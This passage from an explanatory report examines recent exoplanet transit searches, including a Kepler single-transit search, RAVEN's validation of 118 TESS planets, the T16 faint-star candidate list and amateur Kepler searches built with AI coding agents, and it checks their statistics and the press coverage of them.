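| After removing seven stars with more than 30 events each | 3,059 |
| After removing times when many stars dimmed together | 2,494 |
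| After inspection by eye | 32 |
| After checking the Kepler team's warnings about bad data | 8 |
| After checking for expected transits that were absent | 6 |

The six remaining events belong to four candidates. Both networks detected all six, but their agreement is weak evidence because they were trained on the same examples. The researchers also checked whether a nearby star could have caused the dips and found no sign of one.

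| Candidate | Transits observed | Period | Radius (Earth = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler 1752.02 | 2 | 778 days | 3.6 |
| Kepler 199.03 | 2 | 505 or 1,011 days | 2.7 |
| Kepler 1897.02 | 1 | At least 342 days | 4.8 |
| Kepler 1811.02 | 1 | At least 544 days | 3.3 |

The minimum for Kepler 1811.02 is uncertain, because the paper's own list of possible future transits includes a period of 516 days.

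A search for single transits cannot use folding, which limits it to larger planets. Hansen and Dittmann accepted an isolated event only if it was deeper than 500 parts per million, which corresponds to a planet about 2.4 times as wide as Earth around a Sun-sized star. Inspection by eye also makes it hard to measure how many real planets the search rejected.

The same systems may contain smaller, undetected planets. The inner planets in these systems transit earlier or later than expected, often by tens of minutes, which suggests that another planet's gravity is disturbing their orbits. The four new candidates are probably too far out to cause this. Simulations of Kepler-1752 and Kepler-1897 showed that a planet about 1.6 times as wide as Earth could shift the transit times and still be too small for BLS to find. But when the researchers folded Kepler-1752's data at the times predicted for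 such a planet, they found no transit.

Kepler 199.03 may take either 505 or 1,011 days to orbit its star. A transit was due on 7 November 2026 with either period, so it could not distinguish between them. The next predicted date is 27 March 2028, and a transit then would mean that the shorter period is correct.

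## RAVEN: 118 validated planets from TESS data

Lafarga, Armstrong and colleagues (2026) describe the search that made headlines on 3 May in *Automatic search for transiting planets in TESS-SPOC FFIs with RAVEN*. RAVEN, short for "Ranking and Validation of Exoplanets", finds dips with box least squares (BLS) and uses machine learning only to judge them. AstroNet and ExoMiner also judged signals that conventional software had found, but RAVEN runs its own search and takes each signal through to a validation decision. It builds on Warwick's 2020 system, replacing most of the old labels with simulated signals.

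### Searching 2.26 million stars

The team searched TESS's first four years of full-frame images for planets around 2,259,830 stars. All the stars are brighter than 14th magnitude and have reasonably well-measured distances. Nearly all should be main-sequence stars, which fuse hydrogen in their cores as the Sun does.

RAVEN first removes slow changes in each star's brightness. It then runs BLS on graphics processors to search for planets with orbital periods from 0.5 to 16 days. Finding planets with longer periods would often require data from several sectors, the stretches of about 27 days in which TESS observes each part of the sky.

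The program keeps up to five periods per star. A planet's dips also partly line up at half or double the true period, so RAVEN skips those periods once it has chosen a stronger peak. The limits on signal strength are loose, and 5,664,552 signals passed them, about three for each star that had any. Many had periods near 14 days, half the length of a sector, which suggests a fault in the instrument rather than planets.

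### Eight kinds of impostor

To train the classifiers, the team simulated planets and seven kinds of false positive and added their dips to real TESS light curves, so the simulated signals contain real noise. Of these signals, only those that RAVEN's search recovered went into the training data.

Noise and instrument faults are harder to simulate, so the team used a random selection of real signals from the search, leaving out known candidates and very strong signals. Almost all the signals the search finds are false, so few real planets should have ended up in this group.

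| Impostor | Cause of the dip |
|---|---|
| Eclipsing pair | The target is itself two stars that eclipse each other |
| Background eclipsing pair | Two stars far behind the target |
| Eclipsing pair in a triple system | Two stars that orbit the target |
| Planet of a companion star | A planet crossing a star that orbits the target |
| Nearby planet | A planet crossing a different star close by in the sky |
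| Nearby eclipsing pair | Two stars close by in the sky |
| Nearby triple system | An eclipsing pair in a triple system close by in the sky |
| Real false signals | Mostly noise, instrument faults and variable stars |

RAVEN uses two classifiers for each kind of impostor to tell it apart from a planet. One is a Gaussian process, as in the 2020 system. The other is a series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it. RAVEN averages their scores. The inputs include the star's size, the depth and duration of the dip, the brightness of nearby stars and a rating of the dip's shape.

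Two earlier TESS searches, DIAmante and DTARPS, had also trained decision trees on simulated signals in real light curves. Later checks suggested that about half of DTARPS's 772 candidates were false positives. RAVEN goes further by testing for each kind of false positive separately and converting the scores into probabilities.

### From scores to a validation decision

The classifier for real false signals comes first. Only 14,815 signals, about one in 380, scored at least 0.9 as planets.

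The other scores need adjusting, because the classifiers trained on equal numbers of planets and impostors, which are not equally common in the sky. As in the 2020 system, RAVEN combines each score with prior probabilities. They depend on four things:

- how common that kind of system is
- how likely its dips are to appear in TESS data
- how likely RAVEN's search is to find them
- how likely it is, from the position of the dimming, that the dip comes from the target star

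A score of 0.95, for example, becomes a probability of 99.5% if the prior odds are ten to one in favour of a planet, but only 79% if they are five to one in favour of the false positive.

RAVEN does this for all seven simulated impostors and uses the lowest result as its final probability. A signal that looks 99% likely to be a planet in six comparisons but 80% likely in the seventh therefore gets 80%.

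However, a planet can beat each impostor individually by more than it beats all of them together. Suppose all seven comparisons give exactly 99%. Each impostor is then 1/99 as likely as a planet, so the seven together are 7/99 as likely, and the overall probability of a planet is

1 / (1 + 7/99) = 93.4%

If all 118 new planets were in that position, about eight would be false, not the one or so that a 99% limit seems to imply. This case is extreme because usually only one or two impostors are plausible for a given signal, and the lowest result is then close to the overall probability.

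The team also required more than a high probability. To be validated, a signal had to:

- score at least 0.99 against the real false signals and have a final probability of at least 0.99
- pass both limits again after a more detailed fit to its transits
- have at least three nearly complete transits
- have a radius no more than eight times Earth's
- pass a final check by eye for weak signals and irregular noise

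Without the second requirement, the validated list would have had 220 entries. Repeating the calculation with slightly different transit measurements removed 77 of them, about a third. Some of these may have dropped only from just above 99% to just below, so they are not necessarily false. Lafarga and colleagues call for more research into how precise such probabilities are, for RAVEN and other methods.

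### How many planets were new?

| Stage | Signals left |
|---|---|
| Strong enough to consider | 5,664,552 |
| Score of at least 0.9 against real false signals | 14,815 |
| Final probability of at least 0.9 | 3,899 |
| Vetted candidates | 2,170 |
| Validated planets | 143 |
| Newly validated | 118 |
| Newly validated and newly detected | 31 |

Further checks reduced the 3,899 signals to 2,170. They removed 530 that probably came from another star, 624 that were too shallow or changed depth too much between sectors, 461 that were too weak to measure reliably, and smaller numbers that had the wrong period or too few complete transits.

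Astronomers had already established 25 of the 143 validated planets. Of the other 118, 79 were on the official list of TESS Objects of Interest, eight were on a list of candidates reported by other researchers, and 31 were on neither list. Lafarga and colleagues advise against treating validated planets as equivalent to planets with measured masses, although SciTechDaily reports that the astronomers "confirmed" more than 100 planets.

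Press accounts differ on how many of the 2,170 vetted candidates were new. Lafarga's statement in the press release says "nearly 1,000", while a picture caption in Universe Today says over half, which would be at least 1,086. The paper says only "over 1000" in one place and about 1,000 in another, but its other figures allow a closer count. RAVEN's signals matched 912 known candidates, and another 53 came from stars with known candidates but did not match them. Subtracting both groups leaves

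2,170 − 912 − 53 = 1,205

or 56% of the total. The caption is therefore right, and "nearly 1,000" is too low even after subtracting the 31 that the team validated.

However, some entries refer to the same object. Most of the 53 unmatched signals are known candidates at the wrong period, and only two appear to be new. One known candidate, TOI-5139.01, appears four times, at its reported period of 5.95 days and at a third, a quarter and a fifth of that period. The team also marked some entries as unreliable after looking at their light curves.

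### Tests on signals of known status

The classifiers were tested on simulated signals held back from training. With a cutoff of 0.5, they were more than 96% accurate for every impostor except a planet crossing a nearby star, for which accuracy was 92%. This is the hardest case because the dip really does come from a planet. Light from the target star makes the dip shallower, so it looks like a smaller planet crossing the target. With a cutoff of 0.9, more than 99% of the signals each classifier accepted were planets.

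The developers also tested the full system on 1,367 TESS Objects of Interest that astronomers had already classified, mostly using observations that RAVEN did not use. RAVEN was 91% accurate at a cutoff of 0.5, and at 0.9 more than 97% of the signals it accepted were planets. The false positives in this sample were unusually difficult to identify because most had already passed other teams' vetting. But about half of the sample were planets, compared with a tiny minority of the signals in a real search, where false positives could therefore make up a larger share of the accepted signals.

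The new search provides another test, since it rediscovered many objects of known status:

| Status on the official list | Found again by the search | Among vetted candidates | Among validated planets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known planet | 668 | 360 | 25 |
| False positive | 441 | 7 | 0 |

Vetting kept 54% of the known planets and fewer than 2% of the false positives. Three more known false positives are in the vetted list, but with a different period or transit time from the official one. Validation excluded all the false positives but also most of the planets, including at least 108 that had high enough scores but were too large. The result is encouraging, but with only 25 validations, all correct, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 11%.

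### What RAVEN misses

RAVEN becomes unreliable for dips shallower than about 200 to 300 parts per million. An Earth-sized planet crossing a Sun-like star would cause a dip far below that limit, even on a short orbit. Most of the vetted candidates are more than 1.2 times as wide as Earth.

RAVEN also often misses planets that share a star. Of 92 systems with more than one known candidate in its search range, it found at least two candidates in only 39. The simulations used for training had one planet per star, and the search does not remove a strong signal before looking for weaker ones. At TIC 383482813, the team noticed a second set of transits by eye. The search had missed them because four of the five periods it selected were multiples or fractions of the fifth, which belonged to a deeper signal.

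Even so, RAVEN validated two planets around each of three stars. The two planets around one of these stars, TIC 24750448, were not on the earlier lists. They orbit every 3.6 and 10.1 days and are about 2.4 and 3.1 times as wide as Earth.

### Hidden companion stars

A star can have a companion so close that TESS and even Gaia record the two as one star. The companion may have its own planet or be an eclipsing pair. RAVEN includes both possibilities among its impostors and estimates their probability from the light curve and the priors, without requiring an image or a spectrum that could reveal the companion. Its standard is looser in this respect than that of Christiansen's team, which required both an image and a spectrum before validating a K2 planet.

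A hidden companion star can also make a real planet look too small. If the two stars are equally bright, the true dip is twice as deep as it appears and the planet's radius is √2 times the measured value. TOI-2200 b, for example, has a measured radius of 7.0 Earth radii, but with such a companion its true radius would be 9.8 Earth radii, above RAVEN's limit. TESS's light curves are corrected for known neighbouring stars, but not for undetected ones.

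The size limit helps exclude brown dwarfs and the smallest stars. Earlier methods wrongly validated some of these objects as planets. *Three statistically validated K2 transiting warm Jupiter exoplanets confirmed as low-mass stars* (2017) reports that three supposed planets had masses between 9% and 16% of the Sun's. *275 Candidates and 149 Validated Planets Orbiting Bright Stars* (2018) describes six validated planets that later proved false, including these three and two others whose dips probably came from neighbouring stars.

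Limiting the size does not prevent the second kind of mistake. According to *Ephemeris Matching Reveals False Positive Validated and Candidate Planets* (2024), the validated planet K2-256 b is very probably a false positive, because a nearby star dims at the same times. RAVEN guards against this by comparing the measured position of the dimming with the positions of known stars.

### Follow-up observations

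None of the 31 newly detected planets had follow-up observations when Lafarga's team published its results, and none is known to have had its mass measured since. Many orbit faint stars, which makes their masses hard to measure.

At least two of the other 87 now have measured masses, including TOI-2345 b. In *An Ultra-Short Period Super-Earth and Sub-Neptune Spanning the Radius Valley*, Eschen, Wilson and colleagues (2025) found that it has a mass of 3.5 ± 0.85 Earths and a radius of 1.50 Earths, close to RAVEN's 1.56. Their study shares no authors with the RAVEN paper. It appeared in October 2025, before the RAVEN paper but after Lafarga's team had last checked the candidate lists in August, so the planet was new only relative to those lists.

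The second is TOI-1839 b, which orbits its star every 1.4 days. *Two extremely irradiated volatile-rich sub-Neptunes with companions* (2026) confirms the planet by measuring its mass with HARPS, an instrument in Chile that detects the motion of stars. This confirmation is less independent, because Armstrong, one of RAVEN's authors, leads the observing programme.

### The Neptunian desert

RAVEN's main scientific purpose was to measure how common planets are on short orbits, especially in the Neptunian desert. Planets about as large as Neptune, roughly four times as wide as Earth, are very rare on orbits shorter than about two to four days, while smaller planets and hot Jupiters are more common there. *Dearth of short-period Neptunian exoplanets* (2016) mapped this gap in the known population. Poor detection cannot explain it, because Neptune-sized planets produce deeper dips in starlight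 than the smaller planets found at the same periods.

Its exact edges are less certain. Osborn, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) note in *Confirmation of the hot super-Neptune TOI-672 b with NIRPS and HARPS* that the most widely used boundaries came from a sample not corrected for missed planets.

The cause is also uncertain. The star's radiation may strip away a Neptune's thick atmosphere and leave a much smaller planet. Alternatively, some planets may move inwards on elongated orbits and break up when they pass too close to the star.

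RAVEN newly validated five planets in the desert. The most extreme, TOI-7008 b, is five times as wide as Earth and orbits in 20 hours. The simulated planets used for training followed earlier estimates of how common each type was, so few were in the desert. Lafarga and colleagues argue that this made the classifiers less likely to accept planets there, and that the five must have had other convincing features to pass.

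### How common are close-in planets?

The companion study, led by Kaiming Cui, used RAVEN's results to estimate how common close-in planets are around Sun-like stars, including some hotter and cooler than the Sun. SciTechDaily reports that about 9% to 10% of these stars have one, while Universe Today reports 8% to 10%. Both report that 0.08% of the stars have a planet in the Neptunian desert.

The 9% to 10% figure probably leaves out the smallest planets, because the published estimates cover only radii from 2 to 20 times Earth's and periods from 0.5 to 16 days. They also measure the average number of planets per star, so a star with two planets counts twice, and the share of stars with at least one planet is slightly lower.

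As with the K2 catalogue, turning detections into a rate requires correcting for planets that never transit and for those that the search misses. A planet that orbits a Sun-sized star every two days has about a 15% chance of transiting. At a rate of 0.08%, a million such stars would have 800 desert planets, of which about 120 would transit. The search would detect only some of these.

An earlier search, DIAmante, covered 1.4 million stars and listed 612 candidates in the desert. At the 0.08% rate, only about 170 desert planets would transit those stars. The comparison is rough because DIAmante used different boundaries and included smaller stars, but many of its candidates are probably false.

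For population studies, Lafarga's team recommends the 2,170 vetted candidates rather than the 143 validated planets, because people removed some signals from the validated list by hand.

### Agreement with Kepler

The overall rate agrees with earlier results from Kepler, and SciTechDaily reports that RAVEN reduces the uncertainty by up to a factor of ten. TESS's main advantage is the number of stars, and RAVEN searched about 11 times as many as Kepler's final search did. If both searches detected the same share of planets, this would reduce random counting errors by a factor of about √11, or 3.3. The tenfold reduction therefore probably applies only to types of planet that Kepler rarely found.

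The agreement is not completely independent, because the planet rates used to create RAVEN's training data came from Kepler. If those rates were inaccurate, the classifiers could wrongly favour or reject some types of planet. Testing the classifiers on simulated planets of every type measures how often they accept each type, which should correct much of this bias.

Castro-González (November 2026) used Cui's published estimates in a separate analysis, *The Neptunian ridge through the lens of TESS*. The ridge is an apparent concentration of planets just outside the desert, with periods of about three to six days. The savanna, where Neptune-sized planets are moderately common, lies beyond the ridge. For planets five to eight times as wide as Earth, Castro-González found 2.14 times as many per day of orbital period in the ridge as in the savanna.

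Cui and Armstrong (2026) replied in *The Neptunian ridge depends on the choice of linear or logarithmic period*. The ridge in this analysis runs from 2.83 to 5.66 days and the savanna from 5.66 to 11.31 days. Each range covers a doubling of the period, but the savanna is twice as wide in days, so the ridge would have twice as many planets per day even if both contained the same number. Counting planets over equal ratios of period instead reduces the excess from a factor of 2.14 to 1.07, with an uncertainty of about 0.3, so there may be no excess.

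They also simulated 10,000 planets spread evenly in the logarithm of orbital period, then removed 99% of those in the desert. The simulation had no ridge, but counting planets per day of orbital period produced an excess of 2.14, almost the same as the 2.16 measured with Kepler.

Castro-González acknowledges that the excess is not significant when measured by ratio, but argues that the ridge is still meaningful. Planets in the ridge tend to be denser and to lack close neighbours, whereas planets in the savanna often belong to compact systems. These differences are good evidence that the two groups formed or moved in different ways, but they do not show that the ridge contains more planets than a smooth distribution would predict. On that point, Cui and Armstrong have the stronger case.

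The TESS ratio is about as uncertain as the most precise of five Kepler estimates and less than half as uncertain as the least precise, so the improvement in precision here is much smaller than a factor of ten. Cui and Armstrong estimate that confidently detecting a real ridge would take about four times as many TESS candidates of this size. Further TESS data and PLATO, a European planet-hunting telescope, could provide them.

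## T16: 10,091 new candidates around faint TESS stars

The T16 search produced about five times as many candidates as RAVEN, mainly because it covered about 25 times as many stars. The project, based at Princeton University, is named for its magnitude limit: it measures every star brighter than 16th magnitude in TESS's full-frame images.

Earlier TESS searches mostly stopped at about magnitude 13.5, and people checked only some of the signals those searches found. One of the main official searches reached that limit, but its staff inspected signals only from stars brighter than 10.5. *The TESS Faint Star Search* (Kunimoto, Daylan and colleagues, 2021) reported 1,617 new candidates among the uninspected signals from fainter stars.

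Larger magnitudes mean fainter stars, and a difference of 5 is a factor of 100 in brightness. T16's faintest stars are therefore

10^(0.4 × (16 − 13.5)) = 10

times fainter than the usual limit. Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, puts the factor at 16, as does Gohd (2026), in *Scientists found 10,000 possible exoplanets hiding in NASA data*. That would be right for a limit of 13, but it may simply be a misreading of the project's name. Live Science's *Scientists identify 10,000 'impossible' exoplanet candidates* has "16 magnitudes dimmer", which would be a factor of about 2.5 million.

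A star that looks ten times fainter than an identical one is √10, or about 3.2, times as far away, so searching to that distance covers about 32 times the volume of space. Small planets are undetectable around such faint stars, but a hot Jupiter's transit can still be detectable. Several studies had predicted that TESS's images contain tens of thousands of detectable planets around faint stars.

Reports also disagree on the number of stars. Live Science and Gohd give about 83 million, which is actually the number of light curves (83,717,159). A star has a separate light curve for each sector in which TESS observed it. Hartman, Bakos and colleagues (2025), in *The T16 Project*, count 56,401,549 stars, while Roth and colleagues give 54,401,549 for the same data, and Eos also gives 54 million. The later paper's figure is probably a typing error, because only one digit differs and a table in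 the earlier paper also has 56 million.

### Measuring stars that share pixels

TESS's pixels are so large that a faint star's light is often mixed with its neighbours'. To deal with this, the T16 software combines about 50 images into a reference image and subtracts it from each of the other images, which removes the light that stays constant. To express the remaining changes as fractions of a star's light, it uses the star's brightness in the catalogue from Gaia, whose images are much sharper.

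This stops a steady neighbour from making a transit look too shallow, but it doesn't help if the neighbour varies. Suppose a neighbour ten times as bright as the target dims by 10% during an eclipse, losing as much light as the target gives out in total. If 1% of that loss falls within the circle used to measure the target, the target seems to dim by 1%, like a star with a transiting Jupiter-sized planet.

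The software then cleans each light curve in two steps. First, it fits and subtracts changes related to time, the star's position on the detector and the detector's temperature. Then, like Kepler's pipeline, it subtracts patterns that the star shares with others on the same detector, using 200 of those stars for comparison. The second step can also remove part of a real transit. Hartman and colleagues found that it typically makes a planet's radius look about 10% too small, which means the dip loses about a fifth of its depth.

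### Searching and sorting with random forests

A program called CETRA searches each light curve for individual dips, then tests which periods between 0.5 and 27 days line them up. BLS then measures the signal at the period CETRA finds and at half, double and triple that period, because the signal from a pair of stars often fits better at double the period.

These measurements go to a random forest, a set of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the signal is stronger than some limit or whether the star is unusually luminous. During training, a program chooses the questions that best separate the labelled examples. Each tree trains on a different random sample of the examples and measurements, so the trees tend to make different mistakes, and their combined vote is usually more reliable than any single tree. If 60 of 100 trees vote for a planet,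 30 for an eclipsing pair and 10 for no signal, the planet score is 0.6.

Roth and colleagues kept signals with a planet score of at least 0.5. They trained two forests because a single one did poorly on stars that differed so much in brightness. They used the second for stars fainter than magnitude 14.5.

| Training light curves | General forest | Faint-star forest |
|---|---|---|
| No periodic signal | 9,342 | 5,940 |
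| Known eclipsing pairs | 6,395 | 1,160 |
| Simulated eclipsing pairs | 2,309 | 7,298 |
| Known TESS candidates | 3,632 | 91 |
| Simulated planets | 1,456 | 8,517 |

In tests on light curves held back from training, the general forest recognised 87% of the transits and the faint-star forest 93%. About 99% of the faint-star forest's planet examples were simulated, and its test examples came from the same set, so its higher figure does not mean that planets are easier to recognise around faint stars.

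The general forest has a different weakness. The real "planets" it was trained on were 2,095 TESS Objects of Interest, which are candidates. CETRA recovered the same number of known candidates from the first year, and at least 166 of those are now known to be false positives. The forest therefore seems to have been trained on some eclipsing stars labelled as planets.

### From 84 million light curves to 11,554 candidates

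Several automatic checks follow the forests:

- If signals within two arcminutes of each other have matching periods and timing, the software keeps only the strongest.
- It requires a signal-to-noise ratio above 10, calculated to allow for slow noise as well as random scatter.
- It removes groups of signals on one detector with similar periods and transit times, which suggest an instrument fault.
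- It rejects anything more than 2.5 times as wide as Jupiter.
- It subtracts images taken during the dips from images taken outside them, and rejects the signal if the dimming is off-centre.

Another random forest then imitates human vetting. The team trained it on about 4,500 signals that people had judged and set its threshold low to avoid losing planets. In tests, it removed about half of the false signals and kept 98% of the signals that people had accepted.

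| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Light curves searched | 83,717,159 |
| Signals left for people to inspect | About 50,000 |
| After inspection and removal of catalogued eclipsing pairs | 13,880 |
| Separate stars | 11,554 |

At least one person inspected a page of graphs and images for every published candidate. People and the eclipsing-star catalogues together removed more than 70% of the signals that had passed the software. The classifiers were random forests, and human inspection accounted for much of the final reduction. Phil Plait's Bad Astronomy newsletter, in *Astronomers find over ten thousand potential new exoplanets* (2026), instead credits "a form of neural net" with that reduction.

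The total is less surprising given the number of stars. *A search for transiting planets around FGKM dwarfs and sub-giants* (2020) describes an earlier random-forest search by the DIAmante team. A more recent search, led by Matthew Lastovka of the University of Maryland and NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, also included faint stars. According to Spider's Web's *Na starych dyskach były informacje o nieodkrytych planetach. Nikt ich nie zauważył* (2026), that search reduced 47,823 signals to 262 candidates, of which 181 were new and two have been validated.

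| Search | Stars | Candidates | Candidates per million stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAmante, 2020 | 976,814 | 396 | 405 |
| RAVEN | 2,259,830 | 2,170 | 960 |
| Lastovka's team | 639,736 | 262 | 410 |
| T16 | 56.4 million | 11,554 | 205 |

T16 found fewer candidates per star than the other three, which is expected because it could detect only giant planets around most of its stars.

### What is on the list

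The 10,091 new candidates all have repeated transits. The 1,052 already known include 169 confirmed planets and 76 signals that other astronomers have identified as false positives. Another 411 entries have a single transit each. Roth and colleagues describe these only as a starting point for further searches, partly because instrument faults can look like a single transit.

The paper doesn't require candidates to have at least three transits. The team searched each 27-day sector separately, so a planet with a period longer than 13.5 days could show at most two. Eos nevertheless cites a three-transit minimum as part of its argument that most of the new candidates are probably real.

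Gas giants make up 97.7% of the candidates with repeated transits, and only 11 candidates might be super-Earths. The periods cluster around 3.5 days, as expected for hot Jupiters.

Some of the new candidates were missed for reasons other than the faintness of their stars. About 30% of the new candidates with repeated transits orbit stars brighter than magnitude 13.5. Official searches had already detected most of these signals, but 2,479 of them never became TESS Objects of Interest. Most have no recorded reason for rejection, though Roth and colleagues acknowledge that later observations may have ruled some out.

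### One confirmed planet

TIC 183374187, the star whose planet the team confirmed, is old, slightly less massive than the Sun and about 4,000 light-years away. Seven measurements with a spectrograph on a Magellan telescope showed the star's speed varying by 74 ± 25 metres per second either side of the average, which corresponds to a planet with 0.56 ± 0.19 times Jupiter's mass. The planet is about 1.25 times as wide as Jupiter and orbits every 5.06 days.

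The mass is imprecise, but a star in the planet's place is out of the question. Even one with a tenth of the Sun's mass would have changed the speed by about 13 kilometres per second. The team also tested whether a blended eclipsing pair could explain the light curve, using a score that combines how badly a model fits with a penalty for complexity:

BIC = *k* ln(*n*) + χ²

Here *k* is the number of quantities the model can adjust, *n* is the number of measurements and χ² measures the misfit. A lower score is better, and a gap above 10 usually counts as very strong evidence. The planet model scored 116 lower than a model of an eclipsing pair of stars orbiting the target, and 28 lower than a model of an unrelated pair in the same line of sight.

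This result shows that the search can find a real planet that others had missed, but it provides very little information about the other 10,090 candidates. Even if the team had picked the star at random, one success in one attempt would be compatible with as few as 5% of the candidates being planets. The team instead chose a promising signal around a star brighter than many on the list. Roth and colleagues state that the result does not constrain the false-positive rate.

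### How many are likely to be false?

The paper doesn't estimate how many of the candidates are real planets. It warns that eclipsing pairs of stars may be more common than usual in the list, because there were too many signals to inspect each one thoroughly. According to heise's *TESS space telescope*, Roth told New Scientist that about half of TESS's candidates so far have been false positives, and that 3,000 to 5,000 of the new ones should be confirmed.

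Roth's figure is 30% to 50% of the 10,091 candidates. EarthSky's *Over 10,000 new exoplanet candidates revealed!*, however, states in a heading that most should turn out to be real, and Plait also bets on a majority. Roth's figure might leave out real planets that nobody manages to confirm, so it is not strictly an estimate of how many are real.

Objects of known status provide a rough check on the search. It kept 169 confirmed planets but dropped 86 others that it had detected strongly enough to keep. It also kept 76 of the 242 known false positives, nearly a third, whereas RAVEN's vetting let through fewer than 2%. False positives make up 31% of the objects of known status on T16's list. This sample may exaggerate the problem, since ruling out a candidate often takes less telescope time than confirming one. But these objects had also passed the official vetting, which most of the new candidates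 have not.

Hot-Jupiter candidates around brighter stars have a similar record of false positives. Sha, Vanderburg and colleagues (2026), in *The Occurrence Rate of Nearby Planetary Companions to Hot Jupiters*, cite an early check in which 10 of 31 TESS candidates were false. They removed 749 of 2,684 hot-Jupiter candidates (28%) from their own sample as known or suspected non-planets. The false-positive rate for T16 is probably higher, because its stars are fainter and more easily contaminated by light from neighbouring stars.

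Better classification of light curves may not solve this. *A CNN search for ultra-short-period planets in TESS* (2026) examined 19 false positives that had passed official human vetting and scored above 0.9 with a neural network. None could be distinguished from a planet by its folded light curve, and 16 had also passed a test of where the dimming came from. All 19 had very short periods, so the result may not apply equally to T16's hot Jupiters.

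The brighter candidates are somewhat more concentrated towards the crowded centre of the galaxy than the known candidates. Roth and colleagues suggest that image subtraction found planets there that other methods had missed. But crowded fields also contain more eclipsing pairs close to other stars, so blends could produce the same pattern. DIAmante's 2020 search avoided this problem by searching only the least crowded parts of the sky.

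### Why faint stars are hard to follow up

RAVEN's statistical validation would not work for most of this list, because its size limit excludes planets as large as Jupiter. Such candidates need mass measurements. *The TESS Grand Unified Hot Jupiter Survey. III. Thirty More Giant Planets* (2025) describes one survey that makes these measurements, but only for stars brighter than about magnitude 12.5.

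Roth and colleagues estimate the time needed for fainter stars from their own observations, in which 20 minutes on a star of magnitude 14.09 gave an error of 12 metres per second. A planet of Jupiter's mass in a 10-day orbit moves a Sun-like star at about 94 metres per second. They want an error no larger than a fifth of that, or 19 metres per second. For a star of magnitude 16, each measurement would take

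20 minutes × (12 / 19)² × 10^(0.4 × (16 − 14.09)) ≈ 47 minutes

Seven such measurements would take five or six hours. A planet of ten Earth masses moves the star about 1/32 as much, so each measurement would take about 1,000 times as long, or roughly 800 hours.

Ruling out eclipsing stars is much easier. Two measurements of a star's speed, accurate to one kilometre per second, are often enough to expose an eclipsing pair. The team calculates that doing this for all 11,143 candidates with repeated transits would need only 11 hours of exposure, excluding the time to point the telescope and read the detector. At five minutes per measurement, the total would be nearly 1,900 hours, or about 200 nights. The test could also miss an eclipsing pair next to the target, since the target's speed would be steady. Finding those pairs requires sharper images taken during a transit.

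### Has the number of known planets doubled or tripled?

The paper says that the search more than doubled the number of TESS candidates. Some reports turned this into a possible doubling of known planets, and Live Science went as far as "potentially tripling". At the time, 6,273 planets were known:

| Assumption | New planets | Total | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,091 new candidates are confirmed | 10,091 | 16,364 | 2.6 times |
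| Roth's expectation is right | 3,000 to 5,000 | 9,273 to 11,273 | 1.5 to 1.8 times |
| Confirmed in the paper | 1 | 6,274 | Almost none |

Live Science reached nearly 18,000 by adding all 11,554 candidates to the total, including planets already in it. By October, IPAC's reported total had risen by fewer than 200 planets from all telescopes and searches combined. None of T16's other new candidates is known to have been confirmed.

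The paper has passed peer review. Roth and colleagues published it in the May 2026 issue of the Astrophysical Journal Supplement Series. Live Science described it as not yet peer-reviewed, although its article ends with the journal reference.

The team has not yet added simulated planets to the light curves to measure how many the search misses. A full test would mean repeating the original search, which took about six months, several times, although newer graphics processors could be about 50 times faster. Astronomers can't use the list to calculate how common hot Jupiters are until someone measures both the missed planets and the false positives. The first year's data are about 15% of what TESS has collected. Roth told Carpineti that for the second year's data, the team will combine observations of the same star from different sectors, which should reveal smaller planets and planets with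 longer orbits.

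## Amateurs using coding agents on Kepler and TESS data

In autumn 2026, several amateur astronomers used coding agents to write their search software. Coding agents are AI programs that take instructions in ordinary language, write code, run it and revise it based on the results. They are general-purpose, unlike RAVEN, ExoMiner and the other systems described so far, which specialists designed to find or judge transits.

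OpenAI's *Searching for distant planets with Astra*, a post of 24 November 2026, describes two searches by amateurs using coding agents, one of Kepler data and one mostly of TESS data. OpenAI makes the tools they used and employs one of the two amateurs as an engineer, and press reports rely heavily on its post. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's Codex, Astra Help Astronomers Spot Possible Exoplanets* (2026) notes that neither search has produced a confirmed planet. No scientific paper on either search has been found.

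### Bond's search of Kepler data

Kevin Bond, the OpenAI engineer, became interested in astronomy through photographing the night sky, according to the Japanese news report *アマチュア2人がAIで系外惑星の候補探し OpenAI公表、2件は専門家も同じ信号* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Bond used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare published methods of finding transits and combine them into one program. They then tested whether changes to the code improved the search.

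The program uses two AI agents. The first picks promising signals from the light curves, and the second examines them more closely. The underlying methods had already been published. According to *业余天文爱好者用AI“挖星* (2026), a report by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网, the AI read them, turned them into working code and applied it to a large number of stars. Bond set the task, judged whether the program was working and took the results to a professional astronomer.

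The program searched about 100,000 stars and flagged more than 200 signals, ten of them from confirmed planets. Two of the other signals stood out:

| Star | Type of star | Time between dips | Possible planet |
|---|---|---|---|
| KIC 5689121 | Cool, about half as wide as the Sun | 13.8 days | About 2.4 times as wide as Earth |
| KIC 6691030 | Fainter | 4.8 days | Smaller than Neptune |

The first signal should be fairly strong. A planet 2.4 times as wide as Earth blocks 2.4² times as much light, and a star half as wide as the Sun makes the dip four times as deep:

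84 × 2.4² × 4 ≈ 1,940 parts per million

Kepler watched its original field for 1,420 days, long enough for about 103 transits. Even if the noise over one transit were 1,000 parts per million, the signal-to-noise ratio would be

(1,940 / 1,000) × √103 ≈ 20

which is well above the official threshold of 7.1. The noise would have to reach about 2,800 parts per million to hide the planet. Kepler's pipeline would therefore probably have detected this signal if it had searched the star, unless the star is very faint or was in view for only part of the mission.

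### Stars outside Kepler's target list

The pipeline may never have searched it, because Kepler's pixels also captured many neighbouring stars that were not on its target list. The "Kepler Bonus" catalogue covers these stars. Vishal Gajjar of the SETI Institute, a research organisation in California, said in OpenAI's post that Bond's work shows how amateurs with AI can help explore the catalogue.

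To make the catalogue, Martínez-Palomera, Hedges and Dotson (*Kepler Bonus*, 2023) took star positions from Gaia and modelled the blurred spot of light that each star makes on Kepler's detector. Their software fitted all the spots in an area together, so it could estimate how much light came from each star even where the spots overlapped. This produced 606,900 light curves, 406,548 of them for stars that were not Kepler targets.

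Gajjar's comment suggests that Bond searched stars of this kind, but the press reports don't say which 100,000 stars the program covered. The KIC names of the two highlighted stars don't identify them either, because the Kepler Input Catalog (KIC) has about 13.2 million entries, while Kepler had only about 200,000 targets. Faisal (2026), in *Two Amateur Astronomers Used OpenAI's Codex and Astra*, reports that neither star is on Kepler's list of objects of interest, but most of Kepler's targets aren't on that list either.

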